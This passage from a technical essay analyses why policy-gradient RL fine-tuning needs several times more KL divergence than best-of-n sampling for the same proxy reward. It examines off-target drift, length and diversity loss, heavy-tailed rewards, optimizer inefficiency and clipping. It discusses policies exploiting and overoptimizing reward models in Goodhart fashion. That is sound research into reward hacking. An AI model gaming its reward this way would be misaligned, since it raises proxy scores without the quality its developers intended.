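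Unlike best-of-n sampling, policy-gradient training can change the odds between two responses with equal scores, because it changes weights that all responses share, and making one high-scoring response likelier can affect others unequally. Suppose that one in 20 of the base policy's responses has a certain layout, at every level of score, and that the trained policy always uses it. The within-score term is then log 20, or 3.0 nats, even though the layout doesn't affect the distribution of proxy scores. If the score term is 1.84 nats, the same as for best-of-16, the total is 4.84 nats, which is 2.6 times the KL of best-of-16 for the same proxy reward.

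The score term can also contain excess KL, because two score distributions with the same mean can be at different distances from the base policy's. Suppose that, in the standard normal case, a trained policy has normally distributed scores with a mean of 2. The tilted policy keeps the standard deviation at 1, which gives a KL of 2 nats. A standard deviation of 0.5 would give 2.3 nats, and 0.1 would give 3.8. To reach 6 nats, three times the minimum, the standard deviation would have to shrink to about 0.01, so that the policy's responses to a prompt all got nearly the same score. The score term is therefore unlikely to contain a large excess without such a collapse. The within-score term has no comparable limit, so it is the first place to look for excess KL.

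KL in the within-score term can still change the gold reward, because responses with the same proxy score can differ in quality. The proxy does not reward the better ones more, so any benefit or harm would be a side effect of training.

The within-score term compares responses that have the same score, but a reward model's scores have so many decimal places that nearly every response has its own. That term would then be zero for every policy, and the score term would equal the whole KL. To apply the identity to real scores, researchers would have to group responses into bands of similar scores, narrow enough that the reward differences inside a band don't matter and wide enough to hold many responses.

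With that adjustment, both terms can be measured. The total KL comes from the log-probabilities. To estimate the score term, one would sample many responses to each prompt from both policies, score them and compare the two histograms. The within-score term is the total minus the score term. Estimating the score term is hard because the base policy rarely produces scores as high as the trained policy's. At a mean gain of 4 standard deviations, only about one base response in 30,000 scores that high, so the estimate needs either a great many samples or a fitted curve for the tail. Gao and colleagues report the total KL and the average scores but not the split, so the size of the within-score term in their experiments is unknown. None of the theoretical papers discussed here measures the split for a trained policy.

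### Spending KL unevenly across prompts

Reinforcement learning could in principle reach the same reward as best-of-n with less KL. Best-of-n has the same KL on every prompt, however much the scores of the base policy's responses vary, and it gains very little reward on prompts where the scores are nearly identical. A policy that reweights the base policy's responses by exp(reward/β), with the same β on every prompt, has a higher KL on prompts where scores vary more, because this factor varies more there too.

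Suppose two prompts are equally common, their scores are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and the average KL per prompt is k nats. If each prompt gets k nats, the highest possible gains are √(2k) and 3√(2k), which average 2.83√k. If both prompts share a single β, a prompt with standard deviation σ has a KL of σ²/(2β²) and a gain of σ²/β, so the average KL is 2.5/β² and the average gain is 5/β. Setting the average KL to k then gives an average gain of 3.16√k. The prompt with the wider spread gets 1.8k nats and the other gets 0.2k.

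The uneven allocation needs 20% less KL for the same average gain. Best-of-n also falls slightly short of the ceiling on each prompt, which widens the difference. Here, best-of-16 gains 3.53 on average at 1.84 nats per prompt, and tilting with one β could match that gain at 1.25 nats.

This advantage appears only if the KL budget is an average over prompts. Mroueh sets up the problem that way, with one multiplier for all prompts, but Yang and colleagues limit the KL on each prompt separately, so KL can't be moved from one prompt to another. Gui and colleagues do average over prompts, but they measure reward by rank, which always runs from 0 to 1. Every prompt therefore offers the same gain for a given KL, and the best policy has the same KL on each.

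Best-of-n could recover most of the advantage if n varied by prompt. In the example, using n = 3 on the narrow prompt and n = 73 on the wide one gives an average gain of 4.01 at 1.87 nats. This takes an average of 38 samples per prompt, up from 16, plus the work of estimating how much the scores vary. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would get this allocation without the extra samples if it reached its optimum. However, a wide spread of proxy scores may not justify more KL, since the spread may come from errors in the reward model as well as from real differences in quality.

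Reinforcement learning could have had a modest advantage from allocation, but in the experiments it needed several times more KL than best-of-n sampling. Whatever increases its KL must therefore outweigh any reduction from allocation.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

The ceiling of σ√(2k) depends on extreme rewards being rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward as high as you like at a KL as small as you like, so KL sets no useful limit on reward.

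The construction makes extreme responses slightly more likely. It raises the probability of scoring above a very high threshold t to c/t, which raises the average reward by at least about c. The KL is roughly c/t times the log of the factor by which that probability increased. Under a heavy tail, the KL shrinks to zero as t grows.

Suppose the base policy scores above t with probability exp(−√t), so its average reward is 2. With t = 10,000 and c = 10, the new policy scores above t once in a thousand responses, which raises the average reward by about 10 at a KL of 0.09 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the same gain takes only 0.01 nats. At t = 10,000, the new policy makes responses above the threshold e⁹³ times more likely, but its KL is small because it writes them only once in a thousand times.

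Best-of-n can't exploit this, since it never makes a response more than n times as likely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, show that its average reward grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ), where θ describes the tail and a smaller θ means a heavier one. The example has θ = 1/2, and best-of-1,000 raises the average reward by about 56 at 5.9 nats. The policy that puts its weight on scores above a million could match that gain at 0.06 nats. Best-of-n therefore needs about a hundred times as much KL for the same gain, but Zhang and colleagues count this as protection, because it can't reach huge proxy scores while its KL stays small. For reinforcement learning, they propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes very large density ratios much more heavily and so keeps the average reward finite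 at any fixed limit on the divergence.

The reward models that researchers have checked look light-tailed, meaning extreme scores are rare enough that a limit on KL also limits the reward. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat and found a roughly normal distribution. They then searched for extreme scores with an algorithm that edits a token sequence to raise its reward. The best sequence it found was so unlikely under Llama that a policy writing it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and an average gain of only about 0.02. Starling's scores for random token strings had a more ambiguous distribution, and no search covers every possible text. Zhang and colleagues also note that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and in one set of experiments they had to add heavy tails artificially.

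Heavy tails would also let a trained policy raise its proxy reward with far less KL than best-of-n, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found.

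## Explanation one: training changes things the reward did not ask for

The paper that measured the gap also contains the first explanation of it. In the original version, Gao and colleagues wrote that some changes to a policy are "orthogonal to the reward signal", meaning they increase KL without raising the proxy or gold reward. If reinforcement learning makes many such changes and best-of-n makes none, reinforcement learning will need more KL for the same gain. In the more cautious 2023 conference version, they dropped the word "orthogonal" and wrote only that such changes may exist. In both versions they made the remark while discussing whether KL is a good yardstick, and they did not present it as an experimental result.

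A policy can add several nats of KL by adopting one fixed layout, without changing its score. This explanation still needs evidence that ordinary policy-gradient training makes such changes unintentionally, and that they add up to several times the KL of best-of-n.

### How an update spreads

Policy-gradient training can change features of the responses that don't affect the reward, because the same weights produce every response and each response gets only one score. If the best answers in a batch happened to be bulleted lists, the update makes bullets more likely along with the content, and the model then writes more lists for other prompts too. Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective reverses this change unless it lowers the score. Best-of-n can't drift this way because it keeps the base policy's mix of responses at each score.

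Suppose that the base policy writes a list 5% of the time and the trained policy does so half the time. That change adds 0.83 nats of KL. If lists raise the score on only one prompt in four, but training makes them this common on every prompt, the average KL is four times what the gain required. Spillover this complete between prompts could by itself account for a gap of the size that Gao and colleagues found.

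OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a similar spillover in a deployed product. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced much of the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward scored answers with creature metaphors above answers to the same problem without them. Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. Some of the spread may have come from reusing the model's own outputs as supervised training data, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

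The increase in goblin mentions also shows that a conspicuous change can add almost no KL. If one answer in a thousand had mentioned a goblin before, a 175% increase would add about 0.001 nats. Noticeable drift can therefore explain the gap only if it also adds substantial KL.

### Length

Gui and colleagues compared response length at similar win rates. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8b, an open model, on dialogue and summarization data, and used an off-the-shelf reward model as the ground truth for which response was better. Best-of-8 raised the win rate and barely changed the average length. Models trained to a comparable win rate with direct preference optimization (DPO) or a variant called IPO moved much further from the base model, in some cases nearly doubling the average length. In one example, the base model answers a request for a list of dirty words with three words, while the IPO model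 writes a paragraph apologizing and speculating about the asker's feelings.

These results are weaker evidence about PPO than they seem, because DPO and IPO learn from a fixed set of response pairs and never sample from the model during training. Gui and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy such an objective by making both responses in a pair less likely, as long as the worse one loses more. The lost probability moves to other responses, which in their experience tend to be very long. PPO doesn't have this particular loophole. Gui and colleagues also trained a model to imitate best-of-n with a loss that closes the loophole, and it reached a high win rate with little change in length. So changing the weights doesn't have to change length much, at least on these tasks.

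Gui and colleagues add a remark that counts against drift as an explanation of the KL gap. The large differences in length did not show up in the estimated KL. Perhaps the estimates were poor, since KL between two distributions over whole texts is hard to estimate from a limited sample. But it is also possible that a change in length is cheap. The KL between two policies is at least the KL between their length distributions, and the least that a doubling of the average can cost depends on how widely the base policy's lengths vary:

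| Spread of the base policy's lengths | Least KL to double the average length (nats) |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation equal to the mean (exponential distribution) | 0.31 |
| Standard deviation half the mean (normal distribution) | 2 |
| Standard deviation a quarter of the mean (normal distribution) | 8 |

Chat answers range from one line to several paragraphs, so the KL from doubling their average length is probably near the top of the table. It might be very small even though a reader would notice the change immediately.

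Some growth in length also results directly from optimizing the reward. Gao and colleagues mention that optimized policies in other InstructGPT experiments wrote very long answers when a short one would have been preferred, and a reward model that overvalues length would produce that behaviour. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar case, in which answers grew to between 2,400 and 3,300 tokens by the third round under several iterative training methods, while the length-corrected win rate stalled. The judge in that benchmark favours longer answers. Best-of-n would also select longer answers if the reward model scored them higher, so length growth of this kind can't explain a difference between the methods.

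### Diversity

Losing variety can add much more KL than changing length. Suppose that at some point in a summary the base policy chooses between two equally good words, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. A policy that always takes the likelier word adds 0.51 nats of KL there, and 40 such choices in a summary add about 20 nats. Each summary would still look ordinary, so nobody would notice the change without reading many summaries of the same post.

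Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured how much variety PPO removes. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The trained policy's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the base policy's, both in word sequences and in meaning as measured by a sentence-embedding model. A third measure, which counts contradictions and entailments between sentences, showed no meaningful difference.

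Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts. PPO reduced diversity slightly, while best-of-16 matched or exceeded the base policy on the first two measures, so the reward model alone can't account for the reduction. They regard the reduction as evidence of mode collapse, in which a model drifts towards one style whatever the input. Best-of-16 also beat the human-written reference summaries more often than PPO did, with GPT-4 as the judge, so PPO's lower diversity did not come with better summaries.

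This is the closest thing in the literature to a direct observation of the proposed mechanism, but it has gaps. Kirk and colleagues report the diversity of summaries of the same post only for PPO and the base policy, not for best-of-16. Best-of-16 must lose some diversity too, since any method that concentrates on high scores does. Their early tests on instruction following showed no meaningful differences. They suspect that their measures, designed for short texts, work badly on this task, and the trained models' longer answers make the comparison harder still.

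Increasing the KL penalty lowered diversity for a given post even more. At the optimum of the penalized objective, a larger penalty should bring the policy closer to the base policy and so increase diversity. Since diversity fell instead, these runs probably stopped well short of that optimum, and some of the lost diversity may come from noisy or poorly directed updates.

### Drift in more recent training runs

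Training runs from 2025 and 2026 mostly use newer algorithms and different rewards, but several show changes that the reward did not favour. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes a run on Spider, a benchmark of database queries, with rewards from a model that judged quality. A format that the benchmark's evaluator rejects appeared in none of the first 400 responses and in 391 of the last 400. Average response length grew from about 30 tokens to 67, while every other run on that benchmark stayed between 21 and 41. The average reward fell slightly over the same period, from −1.10 to −1.41.

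A format that is absent from 400 responses probably has a true rate below 0.75%. Raising that rate to 98% requires at least 4.7 nats of KL divergence, about as much as best-of-300 sampling, and in this run it did not increase the reward.

The same work has an example in the other direction. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, three runs with the same reward and different random seeds ended up with quite different styles. One fell from 82 tokens per answer to at most five by step 15. Another collapsed in the same way but recovered after step 1,400, and the third never collapsed, so the reward can't have determined the length. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), which trains models on test questions without labels, the average length also dropped, to around 1,000 tokens, and lengths became less varied. An extra reward for varied lengths raised the average to between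 1,500 and 2,500.

Training with random rewards isolates this effect, because a random reward favours no output over another. Best-of-n with random scores returns a random draw from the base policy, so its KL is zero. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 with random rewards and tested them on synthetic arithmetic problems. In one set of 16 runs from a checkpoint with 13.5% accuracy, the best run ended at 80.0%. The average gain was 4.5 percentage points, so the other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. If those accuracies come from sampled answers, the best run's KL from its starting point was at least 1.1 nats, even though the reward carried no information.

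Mao and colleagues also trained a slightly later checkpoint on prompts that kept the instruction to solve a maths problem but replaced the question with random tokens. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. So updates on meaningless questions can change the answers to real ones, provided the prompts share an instruction.

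Researchers disagree about why random rewards can raise accuracy. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) sets out three accounts of the best-known case, in which random rewards raised the maths accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, against 29.1 points for true rewards. The first is that clipping in the training algorithm strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, here reasoning in the style of computer code. The second attributes the gain to test questions the model had seen in pretraining. The third is that clipping is too weak to matter and that random updates harm stronger models less. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) calls the findings conflicting. If the clipping account is right, policy-gradient training has a built-in bias towards the model's existing habits, which would also reduce diversity.

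### Evidence that reinforcement learning stays close

Some recent evidence weighs against this explanation. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does at the same performance on a new task. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several responses to the same prompt, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. Scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed during this training, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered them. They argue that a policy learning from its own samples tends towards the solution closest to its starting point.

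That finding doesn't show that reinforcement learning has little excess KL over best-of-n, because the comparison is with supervised fine-tuning on outside answers, which can be arbitrarily far from anything the base policy would write. Best-of-n is a much harder standard to match. Their KL is also measured in the other direction, as an average over the base policy's responses, so it barely reflects responses that the trained policy favours but the base policy almost never writes.

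Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a toy experiment that fits the first explanation well. They trained a small network to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and rewarded any digit of the right parity equally, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers for a 4. They then calculated which mixture of correct answers was nearest in KL to the original network. Supervised training on that mixture damaged the network's other skills less than reinforcement learning did. The damage in this experiment closely followed KL, so reinforcement learning had evidently moved the network further than it needed to.

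Outside the toy setting, KL predicts side effects less reliably. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise found that GRPO produced smaller KL and smaller performance drops on other tasks than supervised fine-tuning did, but the correlation between KL and those drops across models, methods and datasets was only 0.52.

### Selecting and shifting

A toy model illustrates the difference between the methods. Each response has a proxy score X and a gold score Y, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. Best-of-1,000 picks the response with the highest X, which raises X by 3.24 on average. Because X and Y are correlated in the base policy's responses, this also raises Y by 1.62 on average.

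Training changes the distribution itself, and it could raise the average of X by 3.24 without changing the average of Y. The proxy score would then match that of best-of-1,000, but the gold gain would be zero. This shift has a KL of 7.0 nats, compared with 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and a minimum of 5.25 for that proxy score. The 1.75 nats above the minimum come from raising X without Y, even though the two are linked.

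Training can also shift a third attribute, Z, such as formality, that is unrelated to either score. Shifting its average by three standard deviations adds 4.5 nats of KL divergence and changes neither X nor Y. This is what Gao and colleagues meant by an orthogonal change. Best-of-n only chooses among responses by X, so it can't break the link between X and Y or shift Z.

Nobody knows what mixture of these changes reinforcement learning produces in a real model. An update could also strengthen whatever produces good answers together with whatever produces high scores, and the result would then look much like selection.

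### Why the gold reward suffers so little

The main objection to this explanation is that both methods reach about the same gold reward at a given proxy reward. If reinforcement learning were changing answers in many ways the reward did not favour, some of those changes ought to make the answers worse.

In the toy model, suppose reinforcement learning used about 17.7 nats, three times the KL of best-of-1,000, for the same proxy gain, and all of the excess came from moving Y. Y would then end up 4.3 standard deviations from where best-of-1,000 would have put it, at about −2.7 or +5.9. That difference would be obvious in Gao and colleagues' plots, but they found only a modestly larger early gap and a somewhat higher later peak. Therefore, little of the excess can be in the gold reward's direction.

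The excess could be spread over many other attributes, though. If the 12.5 nats went into 100 independent attributes, each would move by about half a standard deviation. If the gold reward depends on only a few of them, and some of the shifts help while others hurt, it would change little. I think this answers the objection, but only for the mildest form of the explanation, in which the total drift is large but does almost no harm on any measure the gold model uses. Human readers might still object to a change in style that neither the proxy nor the gold model penalizes.

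Gao and colleagues' experiments with a KL penalty are harder to reconcile with this explanation. A penalty discourages drift, so it should remove changes that bring no reward. The penalized policy did reach a higher proxy reward at the same KL, which suggests that some of the KL in the unpenalized runs was avoidable. But gold reward at the same KL did not measurably improve, as it should have if the penalty had only removed harmless drift. The freed KL seems to have gone into responses that the proxy scores too highly. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, so it weakens the explanation without refuting it.

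### What would confirm it

The most direct test is to measure the within-score term, which would have to be about two thirds of the trained policy's KL to explain a threefold gap. Researchers could compare the trained policy's responses with best-of-n samples, since the base policy's samples rarely score high enough. They could choose n so that the average proxy scores match, pair responses to the same prompt with nearly equal scores, and train a classifier to tell which method produced each one. Because the paired scores would be nearly equal, the classifier would have to rely on off-target differences, and its average log-odds on the trained policy's responses would estimate how many nats of KL those differences add.

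On prompts where the base policy's responses all score about the same, an efficient policy can gain little reward and should stay close to the base policy. A high KL on those prompts would mean that behavior learned on other prompts had carried over.

Repeating the comparison and describing in plain language what the classifier found would also help. Many small differences would fit the mild form of the explanation, while developers could remove a single large one, such as a fixed opening sentence. If the classifier did no better than chance while the KL gap remained, off-target drift could not be the cause.

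## Explanation two: the optimizer takes an inefficient path

Off-target drift might explain where the extra KL goes, but not why training would drift when the same reward can be reached with less KL. Each policy-gradient update starts from the policy produced by the last one, and without a KL penalty nothing favours directions that add less KL from the base policy. Using a finite batch of samples also adds random movement.

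Starting each update from the previous policy doesn't in itself waste KL. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang et al., 2024) describes an idealized procedure, a form of mirror descent, in which every update finds the exact policy that maximizes average reward minus a penalty for KL from the previous policy. Each update multiplies every response's current probability by exp(η · reward) and renormalizes, where η sets the step size. Twenty updates therefore multiply the base probabilities by exp(20η · reward), again with renormalization. This is exponential tilting, which achieves a given reward with the least KL from the base policy, so a chain of exact updates stays on the reward–KL frontier even though each update penalizes KL only from the previous policy. Any waste must come from the approximations made in real training.

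### The angle of a step

For a small change to the policy, KL and reward have simple formulas. Let h(y) be the log density ratio of response y, and let σ be the standard deviation of the base policy's rewards on a prompt. Over the base policy's responses,

KL ≈ ½ · variance of h

reward gain ≈ covariance of h and reward = correlation · (standard deviation of h) · σ

and combining the two gives

KL ≈ gain² / (2σ² · correlation²)

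Tilting makes h a straight-line function of the reward, so the correlation is 1 and the KL is as small as it can be.

We can also picture the update as an arrow whose length is the standard deviation of h. This length is measured in the Fisher metric, the standard measure of distance between nearby probability distributions, and KL is half its square. Reward rises fastest in one direction, and the correlation is the cosine of the angle θ between the update and that direction. A step at angle θ has to be 1/cos θ times as long as a step in that direction to gain the same reward, so it uses 1/cos²θ times the KL.

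| Angle from the best direction | Correlation between log density ratio and reward | KL for the same gain, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 2 |
| 55° | 0.58 | 3 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 4 |
| 72° | 0.32 | 10 |

A direction 72 degrees from the best one is still better than a random choice. Responses can vary in so many unrelated ways that a random direction would be almost exactly 90 degrees from the best one.

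The formulas are exact even for large moves in one simple case, where responses differ in many normally distributed attributes and training only shifts their averages. At a constant angle, the gain in proxy reward is then σ · cos θ · √(2·KL). The proxy scores in the experiments by Gao and colleagues eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL. Best-of-n stays close to the frontier, so for the same reward model, dividing reinforcement learning's slope against √KL by best-of-n's would give a rough estimate of cos θ. If reinforcement learning's slope were half as steep, the angle would be about 60 degrees, and it would need about four times the KL for the same gain in proxy reward.

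This angle captures all the waste, including off-target drift. It would support the second explanation in particular only if it changed when researchers changed the optimizer but kept the model and the reward the same.

### Plain and natural gradients on a table of responses

The effect of the optimizer is easiest to see in a policy that is just a table, with one adjustable number (a logit) for each possible response. The probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of its logit. There are two common ways to climb the reward:

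- The plain gradient changes each logit in proportion to π(y) · (r(y) − average reward).
- The natural gradient, which corrects for the Fisher metric, changes each logit in proportion to r(y) − average reward.

A series of natural-gradient steps adds a multiple of each response's reward to its logit, which is exponential tilting. The plain gradient also scales each update by the response's current probability, because common responses are sampled more often. It therefore changes common responses most and rare ones very little, even if the rare ones have high reward.

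In an example with three responses, the base probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and the rewards are 0, 1 and 3, so the average reward is 0.7. The plain gradient changes the logits in the proportions −0.35, 0.12 and 0.23, while the natural gradient, which gains the most reward per unit of KL, changes them in the proportions −0.7, 0.3 and 2.3. The plain gradient is 32 degrees from the natural gradient in the Fisher metric, so a small step along it needs about 1.4 times the minimum KL for the same reward gain.

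The waste is larger when the best response is rare. With probabilities 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 and rewards 0, 0.1 and 5, the plain gradient lowers the first logit by about as much as it raises the third. Most of the KL comes from making the first response less likely, which adds little reward because the probability moves mostly to the second response, which is nearly as bad. The angle is 68 degrees, and the KL is about 7 times the minimum for the same reward gain.

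That factor of 7 applies only to the first small step. Following the plain gradient further in very small steps gives:

| Average reward (0.10 at the start) | KL of the plain gradient (nats) | Least KL for that reward (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.0078 | 0.0019 | 4.2 |
| 0.23 | 0.036 | 0.020 | 1.8 |
| 0.58 | 0.171 | 0.160 | 1.1 |

As the rare response becomes more common, the plain gradient raises it faster, and the policy catches up with the tilted one. The excess KL is nearly gone by the time the average reward has risen by about one standard deviation. In general, if a table has a single best response, both methods end by always choosing it, with identical KL. The path they take doesn't affect the KL, which compares only the final policy with the base policy. An inefficient path is therefore a poor explanation for a gap that persists over many nats.

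Ties in the reward can make the excess KL permanent. Suppose three responses have base probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 1. The lowest-KL policy keeps the two good responses in their original 60:40 proportion. The plain gradient raises the more common one faster, so when the average reward reaches 0.99, that response has about 83% of the probability on the two good responses. The KL is then 0.76 nats, compared with a minimum of 0.64. With further training, the plain gradient slowly moves all the probability to the more common good response, and the KL approaches 1.2 nats, compared with a minimum of 0.69. Most prompts have many answers of nearly equal reward, so this effect could add far more KL in a language model. It would also reduce diversity, as Kirk and colleagues observed with PPO.

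### Why a neural network may differ from the table

A language model uses shared weights for all responses instead of a separate logit for each. This sharing can reduce the waste, because a rare, excellent answer benefits from updates on common answers that resemble it, but it can also increase the waste through off-target drift. Training usually uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. This differs from the Fisher correction, so its effect on the angle isn't obvious.

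PPO's clipping doesn't supply the correction either. Gao, Chang and colleagues point out that clipping treats all responses alike, whereas a limit on KL would let a few density ratios grow large as long as the total KL stayed small. Tilting towards a rare, high-reward response requires such a large ratio. Clipping may also have little effect on the reward. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to Basics* that PPO clipped less than 5% of the time on average in their runs with human-preference reward models, and that removing clipping slightly improved the reward. Much of the time, then, PPO is close to a plain policy gradient with Adam.

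Two experiments suggest that the network and the algorithm, as well as the reward, influence where training ends up. In the first, Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the later checkpoint, arithmetic accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points in the later checkpoint and 2.9 points in the earlier one. The later checkpoint also gained more when the responses came from the earlier one. In a tabular policy, the same samples and rewards would push the same responses up and down, so the difference must come from how each network turns those pushes into changes in its other answers.

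In the second, Ahmadian and colleagues trained one Llama-7B dialogue model against a single reward model with several algorithms. Answers averaged 16.5 tokens after PPO, 39.1 after a simpler policy gradient method and 60.6 after RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. The methods also reached different rewards, so the differences in length don't show how much KL each one wasted.

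A network may also be unable to represent the tilted policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the previous one. The eight random base models produced valid outputs between 25% and 42% of the time. KL-penalized training raised validity towards 100%, but the outputs lost nearly all their variety. By every measure, the trained model was further from the target policy than other bigram models were. But the closest model by one of those measures was valid only 43% of the time on average, and it was closer largely because it had gained little reward.

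### Random noise and the growth of KL

The other proposed source of waste is noise. A batch contains a few hundred samples at most, so each update includes a random part that depends on which responses were sampled. If these random parts accumulate, the policy moves away from π0 without gaining reward.

Noise and steady movement leave different traces. Suppose each update has a steady part of length a, always in the same direction, and a random part of length b, in a new direction each time. Steady parts add up directly, while random parts partly cancel, so that their squared lengths add. After n updates,

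KL ≈ ½ (n²a² + n·b²)

KL grows in proportion to the number of updates if the policy moves at random, and with the square of that number if it moves steadily in one direction. Gao and colleagues report approximately quadratic growth in their runs without a KL penalty. When predicting the benefit of retraining the reward model, they also assume that distances add up, which is true only if the policy keeps moving in the same direction.

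Noise can be the largest part of every update and still contribute little to the final KL. If the random part of each update is ten times as long as the steady part, the two contribute equal KL after 100 updates, but after 1,000 updates the noise contributes only a tenth as much. Independent noise could inflate KL early in a run, but it is unlikely to cause a severalfold gap that lasts to high KL.

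The evidence, though, is a description of plotted curves from one training setup. Lambert shows a different pattern in a GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 with no KL penalty, where the reward climbed over about a million episodes while the KL rose and then fluctuated. The rewards came from a program that checked answers, and Lambert calls the curve healthy.

Ahmadian and colleagues provide indirect evidence that bias matters more than noise. When PPO estimates how good each token was, relying more on its value function makes the estimates less noisy but more biased. Reward was highest with the noisiest, least biased estimates, and fell as PPO relied more on the value function. They attribute this to the pretrained model already concentrating its probability on a few tokens, so that noisy updates do less harm than in a model trained from scratch. They tracked reward over training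 steps and not KL, so their results show that noise doesn't prevent learning, but not whether it increases the KL needed to reach a given reward.

Researchers could measure the noise by training two policies that differ only in their random seed. If noise accounts for most of the KL, the two policies will have moved in unrelated directions, and the KL between them will be, to a first approximation, twice the KL of each from the base policy π0. If both moved steadily in the same direction, they will be close to each other, however far they are from π0. This test would distinguish noise from steady movement, but steady movement can also be inefficient.

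### Steady movement without a useful reward

Training with random rewards shows whether an algorithm pushes the policy in a consistent direction of its own. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the effect on entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. For plain and natural gradients on a table, they proved that random rewards leave entropy unchanged to first order if there is no clipping. Clipping produces a bias, and it works like this:

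1. At most positions in a text, one token has nearly all the probability. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the top token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training, and at 92% after 360 steps.
2. A token with a probability of 0.95 can't become 20% likelier, but a rare token easily can. The upper clip therefore mostly stops training from raising rare tokens, which lowers entropy.
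3. The lower clip mostly stops training from reducing rare tokens further, which raises entropy.
4. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the upper clip had the larger effect in the experiments, so entropy fell.

Entropy fell under random rewards in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, and the two clips also had opposing effects when training included a KL penalty. In a separate test with real rewards and the Adam-type optimizer used in practice, the two clips together lowered entropy by about 0.0009 per token in a single update. If the unit is nats and the rate held for 100 updates, entropy would fall by about 0.09 nats per token, or 18 nats over a 200-token answer. This is a change in entropy, not KL, but sharpening the distribution also increases KL.

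This bias fits the quadratic growth in KL better than random noise does because it has the same sign in every update. It also seems partly avoidable. When Park and colleagues removed the upper clip in a maths task with real rewards, the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model hardly changed (38.2% against 38.0%), but the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 53.5% to 58.5%. The model had therefore lost variety that it didn't need to lose to reach the same average accuracy.

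Clipping can't be the whole cause, because entropy also fell with real rewards when the upper clip was off. Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO rarely clips, but this doesn't rule out clipping as a partial cause. They tested whether clipping affected reward, and a small bias can accumulate without lowering reward. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes more broadly that the policy gradient sharpens a base policy that is already well calibrated, so its likelier answers tend to be better. Sharpening then raises reward even when the training rewards are random, but it is efficient only to the extent that the likelier answers really are better. None of these studies measured KL from the base policy, so they establish a steady drift but not its size in nats.

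### What happens with a KL penalty

A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the base policy, which the plain procedure does not do. If the inefficient path causes the gap between reinforcement learning and best-of-n, a penalty should improve the reward at each level of KL. Gao and colleagues tested this with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, varying only the penalty. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. In the runs with higher penalties, KL levelled off and the gold reward settled earlier, which is equivalent to stopping an unpenalized run early. Because the penalty always widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, they left it out of their other runs.

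The proxy result supports the second explanation, since the KL penalty, a constant pull towards the base policy, recovered some of the wasted KL. But the inefficiency it fixed explains none of the gap in gold reward. Readers who compared the paper's plots also noticed that penalized runs still had much more KL than best-of-n at the same proxy score. A run that had reached the optimum of the penalized objective would have the highest proxy reward possible for its KL, so these runs either stopped before reaching that optimum or used a policy that couldn't represent it.

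Replying to readers' questions online, one of the researchers said more about the result and its sensitivity to the training settings:

- The claim of equivalence to early stopping rests on seeing that the gold curves overlap, and the researchers were less confident in it than in the paper's other results.
- Some other settings had not produced the same behaviour, although it had reappeared in other environments.
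- Penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL, and the researcher guessed that something odd happens in those extra steps. They might simply exploit the reward model further, in which case the difference would disappear with a good enough reward model.

The last guess can be tested. As the proxy gets closer to the gold model, a gain in proxy reward at fixed KL has to become a gain in gold reward. Repeating the experiment with increasingly accurate reward models would show whether the penalty ever gives more gold reward at the same KL.

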